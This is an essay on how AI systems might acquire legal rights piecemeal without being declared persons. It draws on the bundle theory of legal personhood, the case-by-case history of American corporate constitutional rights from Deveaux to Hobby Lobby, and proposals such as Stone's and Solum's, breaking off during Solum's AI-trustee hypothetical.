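# How AI systems could gain legal rights piece by piece, without being declared persons

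## What a legal right is, and how one can be gained without a declaration

No country treats an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a legal person. An AI system cannot own a house, sign a lease or bring a lawsuit in its own name. But courts and legislatures keep deciding narrower questions, such as whether the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech covers what a chatbot writes, whether a program can commit its user to a purchase, whether software can be an inventor or an author, and who pays when an AI system injures someone. None of these decisions makes an AI system a person, but several of them together might let one do much of what persons do. American corporations gained most of their constitutional rights in roughly this way, through separate court rulings over two centuries. Since 2022, several American states have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI.

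### Persons and rights

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Every human being is a natural person from birth. A juristic person (also called an "artificial", "juridical" or "fictional" person) is a legal person that is not a human being. The usual example is a business corporation, but states and many charities are also juristic persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law recognises natural persons but constitutes fictional ones. A child exists whether or not the birth is registered, while a company begins and ends by legal acts. "Fictional" here comes from a Latin verb for making and does not mean that companies are imaginary.

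Legal systems create juristic persons mostly because they are convenient. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental reasons for personhood, such as easier trade and a clear party to hold responsible, from inherent reasons, which rest on the recipient's moral worth. Baeyaert, in *Beyond Personhood*, traces the history of legal personhood from Roman law to rivers and finds that new kinds of legal person often arose from practical needs of governance rather than moral agency. A legislature could therefore give an AI system a legal status without first settling whether it thinks or feels. Chesterman holds that most legal systems could do this, that none must, and that all should refrain for now.

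In *Legal Personhood*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki follows the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld in distinguishing two meanings of "right", a liberty and a claim-right. Jane is free to look at her neighbour's garden, but she has only a liberty, because the neighbour may put up a tall fence. A claim-right always comes with somebody else's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right, because Maria has a duty to pay him.

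Philosophers disagree about why Ali holds the right. On the will theory, he holds it because he can demand the money or release Maria from paying. On the interest theory, he holds it because receiving the money is good for him. The theories can lead to different conclusions about a dog. A dog cannot demand anything, so many will theorists deny that it has rights, but an interest theorist can reply that a law against cruelty already gives it one. An AI system, by contrast, can easily send a demand for payment, but it is far less clear that anything is good for it.

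### One status or a bundle of abilities

Many lawyers think of everything as either a person or a thing in law. Alexander and colleagues describe this division as fundamental to both the English and the continental legal traditions, and they cite a New York judge who called it "all-or-nothing" in 2015. On their account, AI systems count as things everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When a thing does damage, courts trace the damage to a person, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If they find nobody responsible, they treat the damage as an accident of nature.

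Kurki calls the usual theory behind this picture the Orthodox View, which has several versions. In one, whoever holds any legal right or duty is a person. This would make animals protected by cruelty laws persons, which almost no lawyer accepts. Another version requires both rights and duties, which excludes infants. A third, common in continental Europe, treats personhood as the capacity for rights, which a thing must receive before it can hold any. Kurki objects that legislators do not work like this. If they make it a crime to kill some creature, the creature has that protection at once (assuming the interest theory), and separately announcing that it "can hold rights" would add nothing.

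His alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats personhood as a collection of separable abilities and protections, including owning property, being a party to contracts, having access to the courts, answering for one's own wrongs, and being safe from ownership by anyone else. A newborn has the ones that require no action, such as owning property and having a claim in court, and a representative acts on its behalf. A competent adult can also make contracts alone and must answer for the results. Corporations have nearly the whole set. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a similar list: owning property, acquiring rights and obligations, making contracts, suing and being sued. In the United States, protection for speech is also on the list. The Law Commission adds that different kinds of legal person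 can have different bundles.

The bundle theory fits history better than a theory that sorts everything into persons and things. In the American South before the Civil War, enslaved people were property for most purposes, yet prosecutors could put them on trial and they could appeal their convictions. Married women in England and America moved gradually towards full legal capacity. The bundle theory is vague, though, because Kurki cannot say how many abilities a thing needs to become a person.

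In *Shaving Ockham*, a review of Kurki's earlier book on the subject, Fasel thinks a simpler theory would do, in which a legal person is whoever holds *fundamental* rights. These rights protect basic interests, do not easily give way to the interests of others, and can be enforced in court by the holder or a representative. This theory deals with animals and corporations about as well as the bundle theory does. It is less helpful when courts grant an entity contract rights this year and copyright ten years later, which is the kind of case AI presents.

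*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) goes furthest in applying the bundle to AI. It proposes that societies give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as buying or sending messages with little step-by-step direction) only the pieces of the bundle that solve a problem. For example, an agent that earns the money for its own server costs might outlive its owner and then do harm. Leibo and colleagues compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They take this to mean that the law personifies the ship. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the ship gets no legal standing in such lawsuits, because the procedure only lets a court bind owners who are absent or unknown. Their reading better fits who bears the loss, since that is whoever owned the ship.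 But a court can complete the procedure without ever finding the owner, which is the feature that interested Leibo and colleagues.

If personhood is a precondition for rights, someone in authority must declare an AI system a person before it can hold any. On the bundle theory, an AI system can gain rights one at a time, and a declaration, if there ever is one, comes last and confirms what has already happened. Kurki reports that the legal scholar Eva Bernet Kempers has sketched such a "bottom-up" path for animals.

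Even under the bundle theory, not every mention of rights in a law is a step along that path. Virginia's traffic code gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel reads this literally. Kurki reads it as shorthand that spared legislators from repeating the pedestrian rules for robots, and he notes that the same code gives rights to electric bicycles. Kurki's reading is more convincing, because if a driver crushed the robot, the compensation would presumably go to its owner.

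### Standing, and rights for someone else's sake

Standing to sue, the technical meaning of "standing", is the entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court. The looser term "de facto legal standing" means being able in practice to do much of what a legal person can do, without being recognized as one. An injured newborn has standing to sue, through a representative, but almost no de facto standing. A program that buys, sells and sends invoices has a fair amount of de facto standing, but if a customer refuses to pay, only the program's owner can go to court.

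An entity can also hold a derivative right, which judges or legislators give it to protect the people behind it or dealing with it, rather than the entity itself. For example, a rule against seizing company property protects the shareholders, who would lose money if a state seized the company's warehouse. Blair and Pollman (2015), in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, argue that every constitutional right the US Supreme Court had given corporations up to then was derivative in this sense, and that none rested on the corporation being a protected person in itself. They themselves use "derivative" more narrowly, for rights that protect the people a corporation represents, and call rights that protect outsiders "instrumental". They consider instrumental rights weaker because the connection to any human being with a claim of their own is less direct.

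The same distinction applies to AI. If judges protect a chatbot's output for the sake of its readers, the chatbot gains no right. The government may still be unable to suppress the output, just as if the chatbot held the right.

### How American law moves in small steps

American judges usually ask whether something can do the specific thing in dispute, rather than whether it is a person in the abstract. Under the rule of precedent, courts follow earlier decisions, above all those of higher courts, so a narrow ruling becomes a reason in the next case, even if the facts are quite different. *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* (Pollman, 2011) finds this pattern in the law of corporations. Corporate personhood doctrine began as a limited protection for individuals' property and contracts, and the Supreme Court widened it by relying on old cases from other contexts, without a coherent explanation.

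Legislatures can get a similar effect by changing a definition. Many statutes that regulate what a "person" may do or claim also define the word. The federal Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for acts of Congress, counts corporations, partnerships and several other bodies as persons unless the context indicates otherwise. Changing such a list alters who can claim under many other provisions, without requiring a debate about what a person is.

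AI systems might also gain rights by analogy. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor show in *AI as Legal Persons* that the result depends heavily on the comparison a court or legislature picks. If an AI system is like a child, it might get protection against harm but no power to make contracts by itself. If it is like a company, it might get a general power to contract and sue but little protection. They find that the earliest legal writing on AI, in the 1980s, already went right by right, asking for instance whether a computer could be an author under copyright law. They doubt that courts would grant AI full personhood without legislation, unless AI systems had first exercised rights and filled social roles for a long time. But courts can settle single points without a theory of legal personality. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 observation that courts and legislators do their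 work "sometimes without any conception or theory at all" of it.

### Four questions and a trust for a dog

Because a ruling about an AI system may in fact be a ruling about its owner or its users, four questions are worth putting to each one:

1. Whose name is the right in?
2. Who can enforce it?
3. Who owes the matching duty, and who pays?
4. Would the right survive if no human stood behind it?

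Kurki rates AI systems on three scales that partly overlap with these questions: how separate the system's rights and duties are from its owner's, how far others can cancel what it does, and how often it is ultimately held responsible. The fourth question goes beyond his scales and is the hardest test of the claim that AI systems are gaining a status of their own.

Suppose a woman leaves $20,000 for the care of her dog. Under the old common law, the rules judges built up case by case, the person who received the money had obligations, but nobody could enforce them. A dog cannot go to court, and no human had the authority to go in its place. Lawyers called this an "honorary" trust. The official comment printed with the Kansas Statutes' *Trust for care of animal* (2002) explains how a model code solved the problem. The code lets the giver name someone to enforce the trust. If she names nobody,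 a court can appoint someone, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare may ask it to. The idea comes from guardianship rules, which let a concerned person petition on behalf of a human being who needs protection. Neither the statute nor the comment describes an animal as a legal person.

The money is in the name of a trustee, who must spend it on the dog. Kurki suggests that a pet in this position may already own property, which would be a significant item in the bundle, but the text of the statutes makes that doubtful. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Trust for care of animal*, which is nearly identical to the Kansas version, if a court decides that the fund is larger than the dog needs, the surplus goes back to the giver or her heirs unless she arranged otherwise. Courts do not ordinarily take an owner's money away because she has more than she needs. The dog also cannot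 leave the fund to anyone, since the trust ends when the dog dies.

The appointed person, never the dog, enforces the trust. The trustee owes the duty, and the woman's $20,000 pays for the food and the vet. The dog owes no duties in return. If it bites a neighbour, the neighbour's claim is against whoever keeps it.

The fourth question has a mixed answer. The trust outlives the woman and can last for the rest of the dog's life, but it still needs a trustee to pay the bills and someone who could take the trustee to court. Without that second person, the dog depends on the trustee's goodwill, as it did under the old honorary trust.

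## How American corporations gained rights case by case, 1809–2014

A corporation can go to court in its own name, whereas a dog with a trust fund needs a human to go for it. The English jurist William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* taught generations of American lawyers, wrote that every corporation could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, all under the corporate name. Winkler (2018) treats these as the three core rights of any corporation in *We the Corporations*, a history of how American business won constitutional rights. They also make up a large part of Kurki's bundle.

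Blackstone's rights apply mainly against other private parties, while the US Constitution limits what governments may do. The Constitution does not mention corporations, so in 1789 it was unclear whether a company could use it to challenge a law. The Supreme Court never settled this in a single ruling, but Winkler finds that corporations now have nearly all the constitutional rights of individuals, including free speech, due process, equal protection and freedom from unreasonable searches. They still cannot vote, or refuse to hand over evidence on the grounds that it would incriminate them.

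Corporations gained these rights in three ways. Judges let a company exercise the rights of its members. Legislatures wrote rules about a "person", and courts read the word to include companies. In one instance, a remark that was not a ruling became law because later judges kept citing it as one.

### Borrowed citizenship, 1809–1853

The earliest case arose from a tax that Georgia imposed in 1805 on the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, a largely private company with a charter from Congress. The bank refused to pay, and in April 1807 a man acting for Peter Deveaux, the tax collector, entered the branch and took two boxes of silver worth $2,004. The bank expected Georgia's judges to favour the state, so it sued in federal court. The Constitution opened those courts to disputes between citizens of different states, so the bank had to be a citizen or find some way of counting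 as one.

The bank's lawyer, Horace Binney, asked the judges to look through the company to its members, who were plainly citizens, rather than arguing that the corporation itself was one. Deveaux's lawyer replied that the bank had sued in its corporate name, and that the purpose of a corporation is to be separate from its members. Winkler points out that the lawyer who insisted the corporation was a legal person of its own was the one trying to limit its rights.

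Chief Justice John Marshall agreed with Binney in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). A corporation, "that invisible, intangible, and artificial being", was "certainly not a citizen", but the people suing under its name could be, and they had as much reason as anyone else to fear biased state judges. Marshall admitted that some of the English precedents pointed the other way. English judges had read the word "inhabitants" to include corporations themselves, without looking at their members, so that the corporations could be taxed for a town's bridges and its poor. He also rejected a comparison with a trustee, who is a real person and sues in his own right, because he thought the corporate name only stood for the members.

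The decision gave companies access to federal courts but no other rights. Marshall did not rule on whether Georgia could tax the bank, and the bank benefited only briefly because Congress refused by one vote to renew its charter in 1811.

Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819) concerned a corporation's right to keep the form its founders gave it. New Hampshire's legislature had rewritten the college's royal charter of 1769, enlarged its board and given state officials power over it. The old trustees sued to recover the college's records and seal. The Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Marshall again called a corporation a mere creature of law, with only those properties that its charter gave it or that its existence required. But he held that the charter was protected because donors had given money for a lasting purpose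 and the college took their place after they died. The right therefore protected human beings, though most of them were dead. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a state could avoid this limit by reserving the power to amend a charter when it granted one, and states soon did so routinely.

*Deveaux* meanwhile caused trouble in the lower courts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1806 that no plaintiff in this kind of case could come from the same state as any defendant. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, explains that this rule was simple to apply to individuals but hard to apply to a company with many shareholders. A single shareholder from the opposing party's state could keep a railroad out of federal court, or let it get out of one.

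In Louisville Railroad v. Letson (1844), a New Yorker sued a South Carolina railroad for breach of contract, and the railroad tried to avoid federal court by pointing to the citizenship of some of its members. The Court stopped looking at members and held that a corporation is "capable of being treated as a citizen" of the state that created it, as much as a natural person is. Justice James Wayne added that Marshall had come to doubt *Deveaux*. Although people describe the new rule as a corporate right, in this case it helped the person suing the company.

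Nine years later the Court reached the same result with a different explanation. In Marshall v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad (1853), a lobbyist sued for $50,000 that he said the railroad had promised him for getting a law through Virginia's legislature. (He lost because the Court would not enforce such a bargain.) To decide whether it could hear the case, the Court again looked at the shareholders' citizenship, but it presumed that all of them were citizens of the state that had chartered the company and allowed no evidence to the contrary. This was plainly false for a railroad with investors in several states, and three justices objected. In 1958 Congress replaced the presumption with a statute that defines a corporation's citizenship directly.

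Between 1809 and 1853, judges continued to base the right on the people behind the company, but they stopped checking who those people were.

### Why a New York insurer had no citizen's privileges in Virginia

Samuel Paul sold fire insurance in Virginia for New York companies. Virginia required out-of-state insurers to deposit bonds with its treasurer before their agents could get a licence. Paul's companies made no deposit, but he sold a policy anyway, and a court fined him $50. In Paul v. Virginia (1869), he relied on the constitutional clause that entitles the citizens of each state to the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others. He argued that if a corporation was a citizen of New York when it sued, it was also one when it sold insurance.

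The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Stephen Field wrote that "citizens" in this clause means natural persons who owe allegiance to a state. He held that a corporation exists only under the law of the state that created it, and that other states may admit it on their own terms or keep it out. Field also refused to look through the company to its shareholders. Following an 1839 opinion by Chief Justice Roger Taney, he reasoned that shareholders who want a citizen's rights when they trade through a company should also bear a citizen's responsibility for its debts. That would abolish limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in.

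Taney's argument is the best objection to borrowed rights, and nobody has fully answered it. It applies equally to the federal court cases, where the justices had let a company rely on its shareholders' citizenship without making them liable for its debts. After *Paul*, a corporation was treated as a citizen when suing in federal court but not when trading in other states.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Santa Clara

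The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 to protect formerly enslaved people, forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. In 1879 California adopted a constitution that let ordinary owners subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property but denied railroads the same deduction. The Southern Pacific, which had a $46 million mortgage, refused to pay the tax and arranged test cases.

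The railroad won in the lower federal court, where Field, the author of *Paul*, sat as a circuit judge. He reasoned that people do not lose their right to equal treatment when they form a company, and that a burden on the company's property is a burden on theirs, since "otherwise nobody would be injured". This was Binney's argument, now applied to property.

Roscoe Conkling represented the railroad when one of these cases, from San Mateo County, reached the Supreme Court in 1882. He was a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment. He produced the committee's unpublished journal and told the justices that the drafters had changed "citizen" to "person" to include companies. The journal was real, but the drafters had never made that change. Winkler (2018), in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement*, quotes a historian who called Conkling's account "a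 deliberate, brazen forgery". The justices held the case for three years and then dismissed it because the railroad had paid the tax.

The Supreme Court heard Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad in January 1886. According to the printed report, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the lawyers began that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, because all the justices thought it did.

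The Court decided the case on May 10 without relying on that view. State officials had included the fences along the track when they valued the railroad, and Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that California law did not allow this. He found that the tax on the fences could not be separated from the rest, so the Court struck down the whole tax and, he wrote, did not need to consider the constitutional questions. Harkins, whose 2014 law review article reconstructs the episode from dockets and letters, doubts that the fences were a real obstacle. The county's brief gave their value, $300 a mile, so the Court could have subtracted it. He concludes that the justices wanted to avoid the larger question, and Field complained in a companion case that they had done so.

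The Court's official reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, prepared its decisions for publication. On May 26 he sent Waite his note of the remark and asked whether it was correct. Waite replied that the note was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to mention the remark, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question". Davis printed it and also wrote a headnote, a summary above the opinion that has no legal force. The headnote begins, "The defendant Corporations are persons within the intent of the clause". Anyone who read only the headnote would have taken this for the Court's holding.

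Harkins believes that Davis, a former railroad company president, meant to mislead. But Davis was also Waite's close friend, and some of his other headnotes contain mistakes, so carelessness explains the facts about as well. In 1906 the Court reminded a lawyer who had relied on another of Davis's headnotes that headnotes are only the reporter's work.

### How the headnote became law

Unlike Davis, Field wrote with the authority of the Court. In *Pembina Mining Company v. Pennsylvania* (1888), a Colorado company objected to a fee that Pennsylvania charged out-of-state corporations for keeping an office there. The company lost because, under *Paul*, a state could set its own terms for out-of-state corporations. In rejecting the claim, Field wrote that there is "no doubt that a private corporation is included" under the word "person". He did not cite *Santa Clara*, and his only reason was a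 sentence describing corporations as associations of individuals.

In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), a train had killed three hogs in Iowa at a place where the railroad could have built a fence, and state law made the railroad pay double their value. The railroad argued that this denied it equal protection and due process, and it lost that case too. Field nevertheless agreed with its lawyer that corporations are persons under the amendment and wrote that "it was so held" in *Santa Clara*. He cited page 396, which contains Davis's account of Waite's remark, but the Court's opinion starts on page 397.

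Harkins counts seven opinions between 1888 and 1892 in which Field made this assertion. The company lost all seven cases, so the assertion did not affect the outcomes and the winning side had no reason to dispute it. Each opinion could also cite the earlier ones. Harlan had written in *Santa Clara* that the Court was not deciding the question, but by 1896 he wrote that it was "now settled", and the Court began to strike down state laws on that basis. Winkler cites a count of the Fourteenth Amendment cases the justices decided between 1868 and 1912, in which 28 were about the rights of African Americans and 312 were about the rights of corporations.

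Field did not need to deceive the Court to win its agreement. The county's lawyer had conceded in *Santa Clara* that corporations were persons and said he presumed nobody had ever questioned it. English and American statutes had long used "person" to include corporations. The law professor Pamela Karlan treats Waite's remark as significant and writes that the Court "casually affirmed" the railroad's position. Even Harkins grants that the result may have been nearly inevitable.

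The justices of the day were inconsistent about whether *Santa Clara* had decided the point. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote in 1887, sitting in a lower court, that it had. The next year, in an opinion for the Supreme Court, he treated the point as still open. This may be partly because justices then seldom circulated their opinions before announcing them, so the others often agreed to the outcome of a case without having approved the reasoning.

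Even if a company is a "person," it may not be entitled to all of a person's protections. The county's lawyer had argued that the state created corporations and could decide how far to protect them, and a reasoned opinion would have had to respond. By relying on the headnote, the Court adopted a conclusion that none of its opinions had defended, which is a large part of why Pollman finds the doctrine incoherent. No justice publicly challenged the doctrine until Hugo Black dissented in 1938.

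### A company's papers and the right to stay silent

In Hale v. Henkel (1906), a grand jury investigating the tobacco trust ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of a company in the trade, to produce many of the company's documents. Hale refused, arguing in part that they might incriminate the company, and a judge held him in contempt.

The Supreme Court ruled that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. Justice Henry Brown wrote that an individual owes the state no duty to open his affairs to it. The state creates a corporation, however, and gives it special powers on the assumption that it will serve the public, so Brown reasoned that the state keeps the right to find out whether the corporation has exceeded those powers. Blackstone had said much the same about corporations, which the authorities of his day could "visit", or inspect, and correct.

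Yet in the same opinion Brown gave companies some protection against unreasonable searches, and thought that an order for nearly all of a firm's papers went too far. He described a corporation as "an association of individuals under an assumed name", whose members do not give up that protection by organising, although he had refused companies another right by treating the corporation as a separate creature.

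The pattern supports Winkler's main claim. Judges who took seriously the idea that corporations are people, as Brown did on incrimination, tended to ask which rights suited this special kind of person, and gave it fewer. When judges instead based a company's rights on those of its members, there was no obvious limit to what they could grant. Yet people who dislike corporate rights often blame the idea that corporations are people.

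### Speech that the public might want to hear

For a time the Court let corporations claim property rights but not rights of personal liberty. This distinction was hard to maintain for newspapers, because most of them were corporations and a free press would mean little if the government could censor companies. Civil rights organisations incorporated too. When Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Court ruled in 1958 that the organisation could resist on behalf of its members, who had good reason to fear exposure. Atkinson (2022) places this case and *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the leading decision on libel and the press, in the same line of cases as the modern decisions on business spending on politics.

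First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978) moved the argument away from a corporation's members. Massachusetts barred business corporations from spending money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected their business. Under the law, a question about taxing individuals never qualified. Several companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. The state's highest court asked how far corporations have free-speech rights and concluded that they have them only where their own business or property is at stake.

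Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a five-to-four majority, asked instead whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment, the Constitution's guarantee of free speech, was meant to protect. He concluded that debate about a referendum clearly was protected, and that its value in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". Powell built on a case that consumers associated with the activist Ralph Nader had won two years earlier, when the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices because buyers had an interest in knowing them. Lawyers call this a listener's right, meaning the free-speech interest of the person who receives a message, whoever or whatever produced it.

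Powell still accepted corporate personhood. In a footnote he wrote that it had been settled for almost a century that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, and cited *Santa Clara*. In another he explained that companies lack some rights because certain guarantees are "purely personal", and that whether a given guarantee is depends on its nature, history and purpose. This is the nearest the Court has come to a general test for which rights corporations have.

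Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that a company's speech does not serve self-expression, a main purpose of free speech, and deserves less protection when it does not come from an individual's choice. Justice William Rehnquist, also dissenting, returned to Marshall's description of the corporation as a creature of law. He argued that a state that grants a company perpetual life and limited liability may attach conditions, and that a company does not need the right to campaign on political questions to run its business.

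Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010) extended *Bellotti* from referendums to elections. A small nonprofit corporation had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts out of their own funds shortly before an election. By five votes to four the Court struck down the ban and with it the rule against independent corporate spending on candidates. (Companies still may not give money directly to a federal candidate.)

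Justice Anthony Kennedy used both of the older arguments, that corporations are associations of citizens who should not lose their voice by organising, and that voters are entitled to hear from them. In an interview for Chicago Booth's *Why Corporations Always Win at the Supreme Court*, Winkler notes that Kennedy's opinion never calls corporations people. In *The Personhood Paradox*, Padfield asks whether the decision amounts to a rejection of corporate personhood. Justice Antonin Scalia supported the listeners' side in his concurrence, writing, "The Amendment is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers." Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires".

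The association argument is weaker than the argument from listeners. Winkler objects that the Court has never worked out who the members of a large company are. Shareholders of a public corporation vote for different parties, and many hold their shares through funds and do not know what they own, so a political advertisement can hardly express all their views. The argument from listeners avoids this difficulty because listeners have an interest in hearing a message whether or not anyone at the company believes it.

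### "Person" and "personal"

Two more recent cases depended on the wording of statutes. In the first, the telephone company AT&T had given documents to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) during an investigation into whether it overcharged a programme for schools. A trade association of its competitors asked to see them under the Freedom of Information Act. That law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that "personal" must include corporations because the federal definition of "person" does.

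A federal appeals court accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0 in FCC v. AT&T (2011). Congress had defined "person" to include corporations but had not defined "personal", so the Court gave "personal" its ordinary meaning. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an adjective does not always follow its noun in meaning ("crabbed" has little to do with crabs), and that people do not usually speak of a company's personal life or personal tragedy.

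In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores (2014), whether a company could bring the claim depended on the definition of "person". Federal rules required large employers to include contraception in their employees' health insurance. The Green family, which owns the Hobby Lobby craft stores, believed that some of the methods could end a pregnancy. The family and the company relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which forbids the federal government to substantially burden "a person's" exercise of religion without a very strong reason. The act does not define "person", so Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a five-to-four majority, used the Dictionary Act's default definition, which includes corporations. The government had conceded that a nonprofit such as a church could be a person under the 1993 act. Alito replied that no definition of the word covers human beings and nonprofit corporations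 but leaves out businesses.

He also gave the older justification, that a corporation is "a form of organization used by human beings" and that protecting its religious exercise protects the people who own and control it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the exercise of religion is characteristic of natural persons, and that a business employs people of every faith. Two of the four dissenters did not join the part of her opinion on whether companies can bring such claims.

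Winkler makes the same criticism that Taney made 175 years earlier. If a customer slips in a Hobby Lobby shop and sues the Greens personally, the Greens will tell the court that the company is a separate person whose debts they do not owe. Yet they ask the court to treat the company and the family as one when their religion is at issue.

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) interprets a statute, so Congress could undo it by changing the statutory definition of "person." Congress cannot undo *Citizens United* that way, because that ruling interprets the Constitution. Rights that depend on a statutory definition can be granted or removed quickly.

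### How well the comparison fits AI

Courts derived most of these rights from the rights of people: the bank's members in *Deveaux*, the donors in *Dartmouth College*, the owners of the railroad's property in Field's tax opinions, and a family in *Hobby Lobby*. An AI system has makers, owners and users, but it is not an association of them. Luigi Zingales, an economist who interviewed Winkler for Chicago Booth, concluded that a language model has no claim to these rights under the association theory.

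Marshall v. Baltimore and Ohio weakens this answer. The Court still based the railroad's right on its shareholders, but no longer allowed anyone to ask who they were. A company run by an AI system would probably benefit from the same rule, as long as it was a properly registered corporation. It would gain rights that judges had created to protect people, without having to show that any people were involved.

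Winkler accepts that the separate-person theory of the corporation might fit AI better, but he asks what purpose the status would serve. Roman law let certain companies own property in their own name because partnerships collapsed whenever a partner died, and he sees no equally clear problem for AI personhood to solve. He also thinks a recognised person has only the rights suitable to its kind, as a child does. The Volokh Conspiracy review *No, Corporations Aren't People, and It's a Good Thing, Too* covers the same history but prefers the association theory, because it has protected shareholders better. Both agree that personhood by itself has brought only modest benefits. Under *Hale*, for example, whoever creates a legal person can demand to inspect its records, which for an AI system would include very thorough logs.

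Statutory definitions would be the quickest route to rights for AI systems. None of the words in the Dictionary Act's definition of "person" describes software, and after *FCC v. AT&T* a court is unlikely to interpret one to cover it. A legislature could add AI systems to such a definition in one line, or exclude them, as several states have done. But a state cannot override a federal court's reading of the Constitution.

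A careless remark about AI could spread as Waite's did, though it would face more obstacles. Judges now read each other's drafts, and anyone can check a citation in seconds. The railroads also had money, a steady supply of similar cases and a clear interest in the answer. An AI system has no money to hire a lawyer, and the companies that do will mostly argue for their own rights. Still, no party in Field's seven cases had a reason to object to his sentence, because the companies were losing anyway. A judge would meet just as little resistance if they rejected a claim involving an AI system and added in passing that such systems may of course hold a particular right.

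*Bellotti* is the exception to all of this because it rests on the value of speech to listeners, so the speaker needs no members. Scalia's sentence about speech and speakers would, as written, also cover a machine's output. Judges have not followed it literally, though, and evidently still give some weight to who is speaking. In 2011 a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States, although their advertisements might have informed voters as well as anyone else's. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion in 2012.

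Somebody would also have to bring a case about a machine's output. The bank in *Bellotti* could go to court because Blackstone's rule already let it sue in its own name. A chatbot can't do that, so its maker or its readers would have to bring the case, and the court's order would be addressed to them.

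## Direct requests for non-human personhood, 1972–2022

Companies gained rights one dispute at a time, but between 1972 and 2022 people also asked courts and legislatures directly to recognise forests, whales, a monkey, an elephant, a river and robots as legal persons. Courts refused most of these requests. Legislatures occasionally agreed, and when they did, they appointed humans to act for the new person.

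### Stone's polluted stream

In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (1972) proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and the rest of the natural environment. Stone, a law professor, expected people to laugh, but he pointed out that new rights had usually sounded absurd until somebody granted them. In 1875, for example, a Wisconsin court refused to let a woman practise law because it thought nature had not fitted women for "forensic strife". Stone's proposal would still allow people to cut down trees. A river's rights could be partial, like those of corporations, which can't refuse to incriminate themselves.

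Stone gave three tests for whether something holds rights. It must be able to start a lawsuit, the court must consider the injury to the thing itself, and the remedy must benefit it. A stream polluted by a mill failed all three under the common law. Only a downstream landowner could sue, and he might be a polluter too, or depend on the mill for his living. If he did sue, the court weighed his losses against what the mill would lose by stopping the pollution. In Stone's example, a polluter does $10,000 of damage to a stream every year, but the landowners who sue lose only $3,000. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000 a year, the polluter pays the landowners and keeps polluting, and none of the money goes to restocking the fish.

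Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for threatened land, as they already appoint someone to manage the affairs of a senile person or a bankrupt company. A group such as the Environmental Defense Fund could apply to be the guardian, inspect the land and sue in its name. Because no human beneficiary would be watching the guardian, Stone suggested that the state's attorney general do so, as with charities. The model code on pet trusts later addressed a similar problem.

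Stone answered the complaint that nobody knows what a forest needs by saying that he could tell when his lawn needed water. The lawyer Davis Keeler raised a more serious objection in a reply also titled *Should Trees Have Standing?* He argued that felling a forest harms only the people who enjoyed it, so the interests Stone wanted to protect were theirs. Keeler may well be right, but the missing $7,000 in Stone's example doesn't depend on whose interests they are. If a court counted the damage to the stream, the polluter would owe more, even if the only reason for counting it was that people like clean rivers.

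When the article appeared, the Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club could challenge a Disney ski resort planned for a valley in the Sequoia National Forest. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) the Court ruled against the club by four votes to three, because it had not claimed that its own members used the valley. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and argued that the valley should be able to sue in its own name. The ruling left the club free to amend its complaint, which it did by mentioning its members' visits. Because environmental groups have mostly sued on that basis since, few lawyers have needed to argue that a natural place has rights of its own.

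### Solum's two cases

Stone (1972) mentioned "humanoids, computers, and so forth" only in a footnote. Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) used two hypothetical cases to consider whether an AI system could be a legal person. In one, someone appoints an AI system as a trustee. In the other, an AI system claims constitutional rights.

Lawrence Solum, also a law professor, imagined an AI becoming a trustee in stages. At first, a program invests the money and sends out the payments while a human trustee supervises. Then people begin to write trusts that require the human trustee to follow the program's investment advice, because the program invests better. Finally, someone writes a trust with no human trustee, to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

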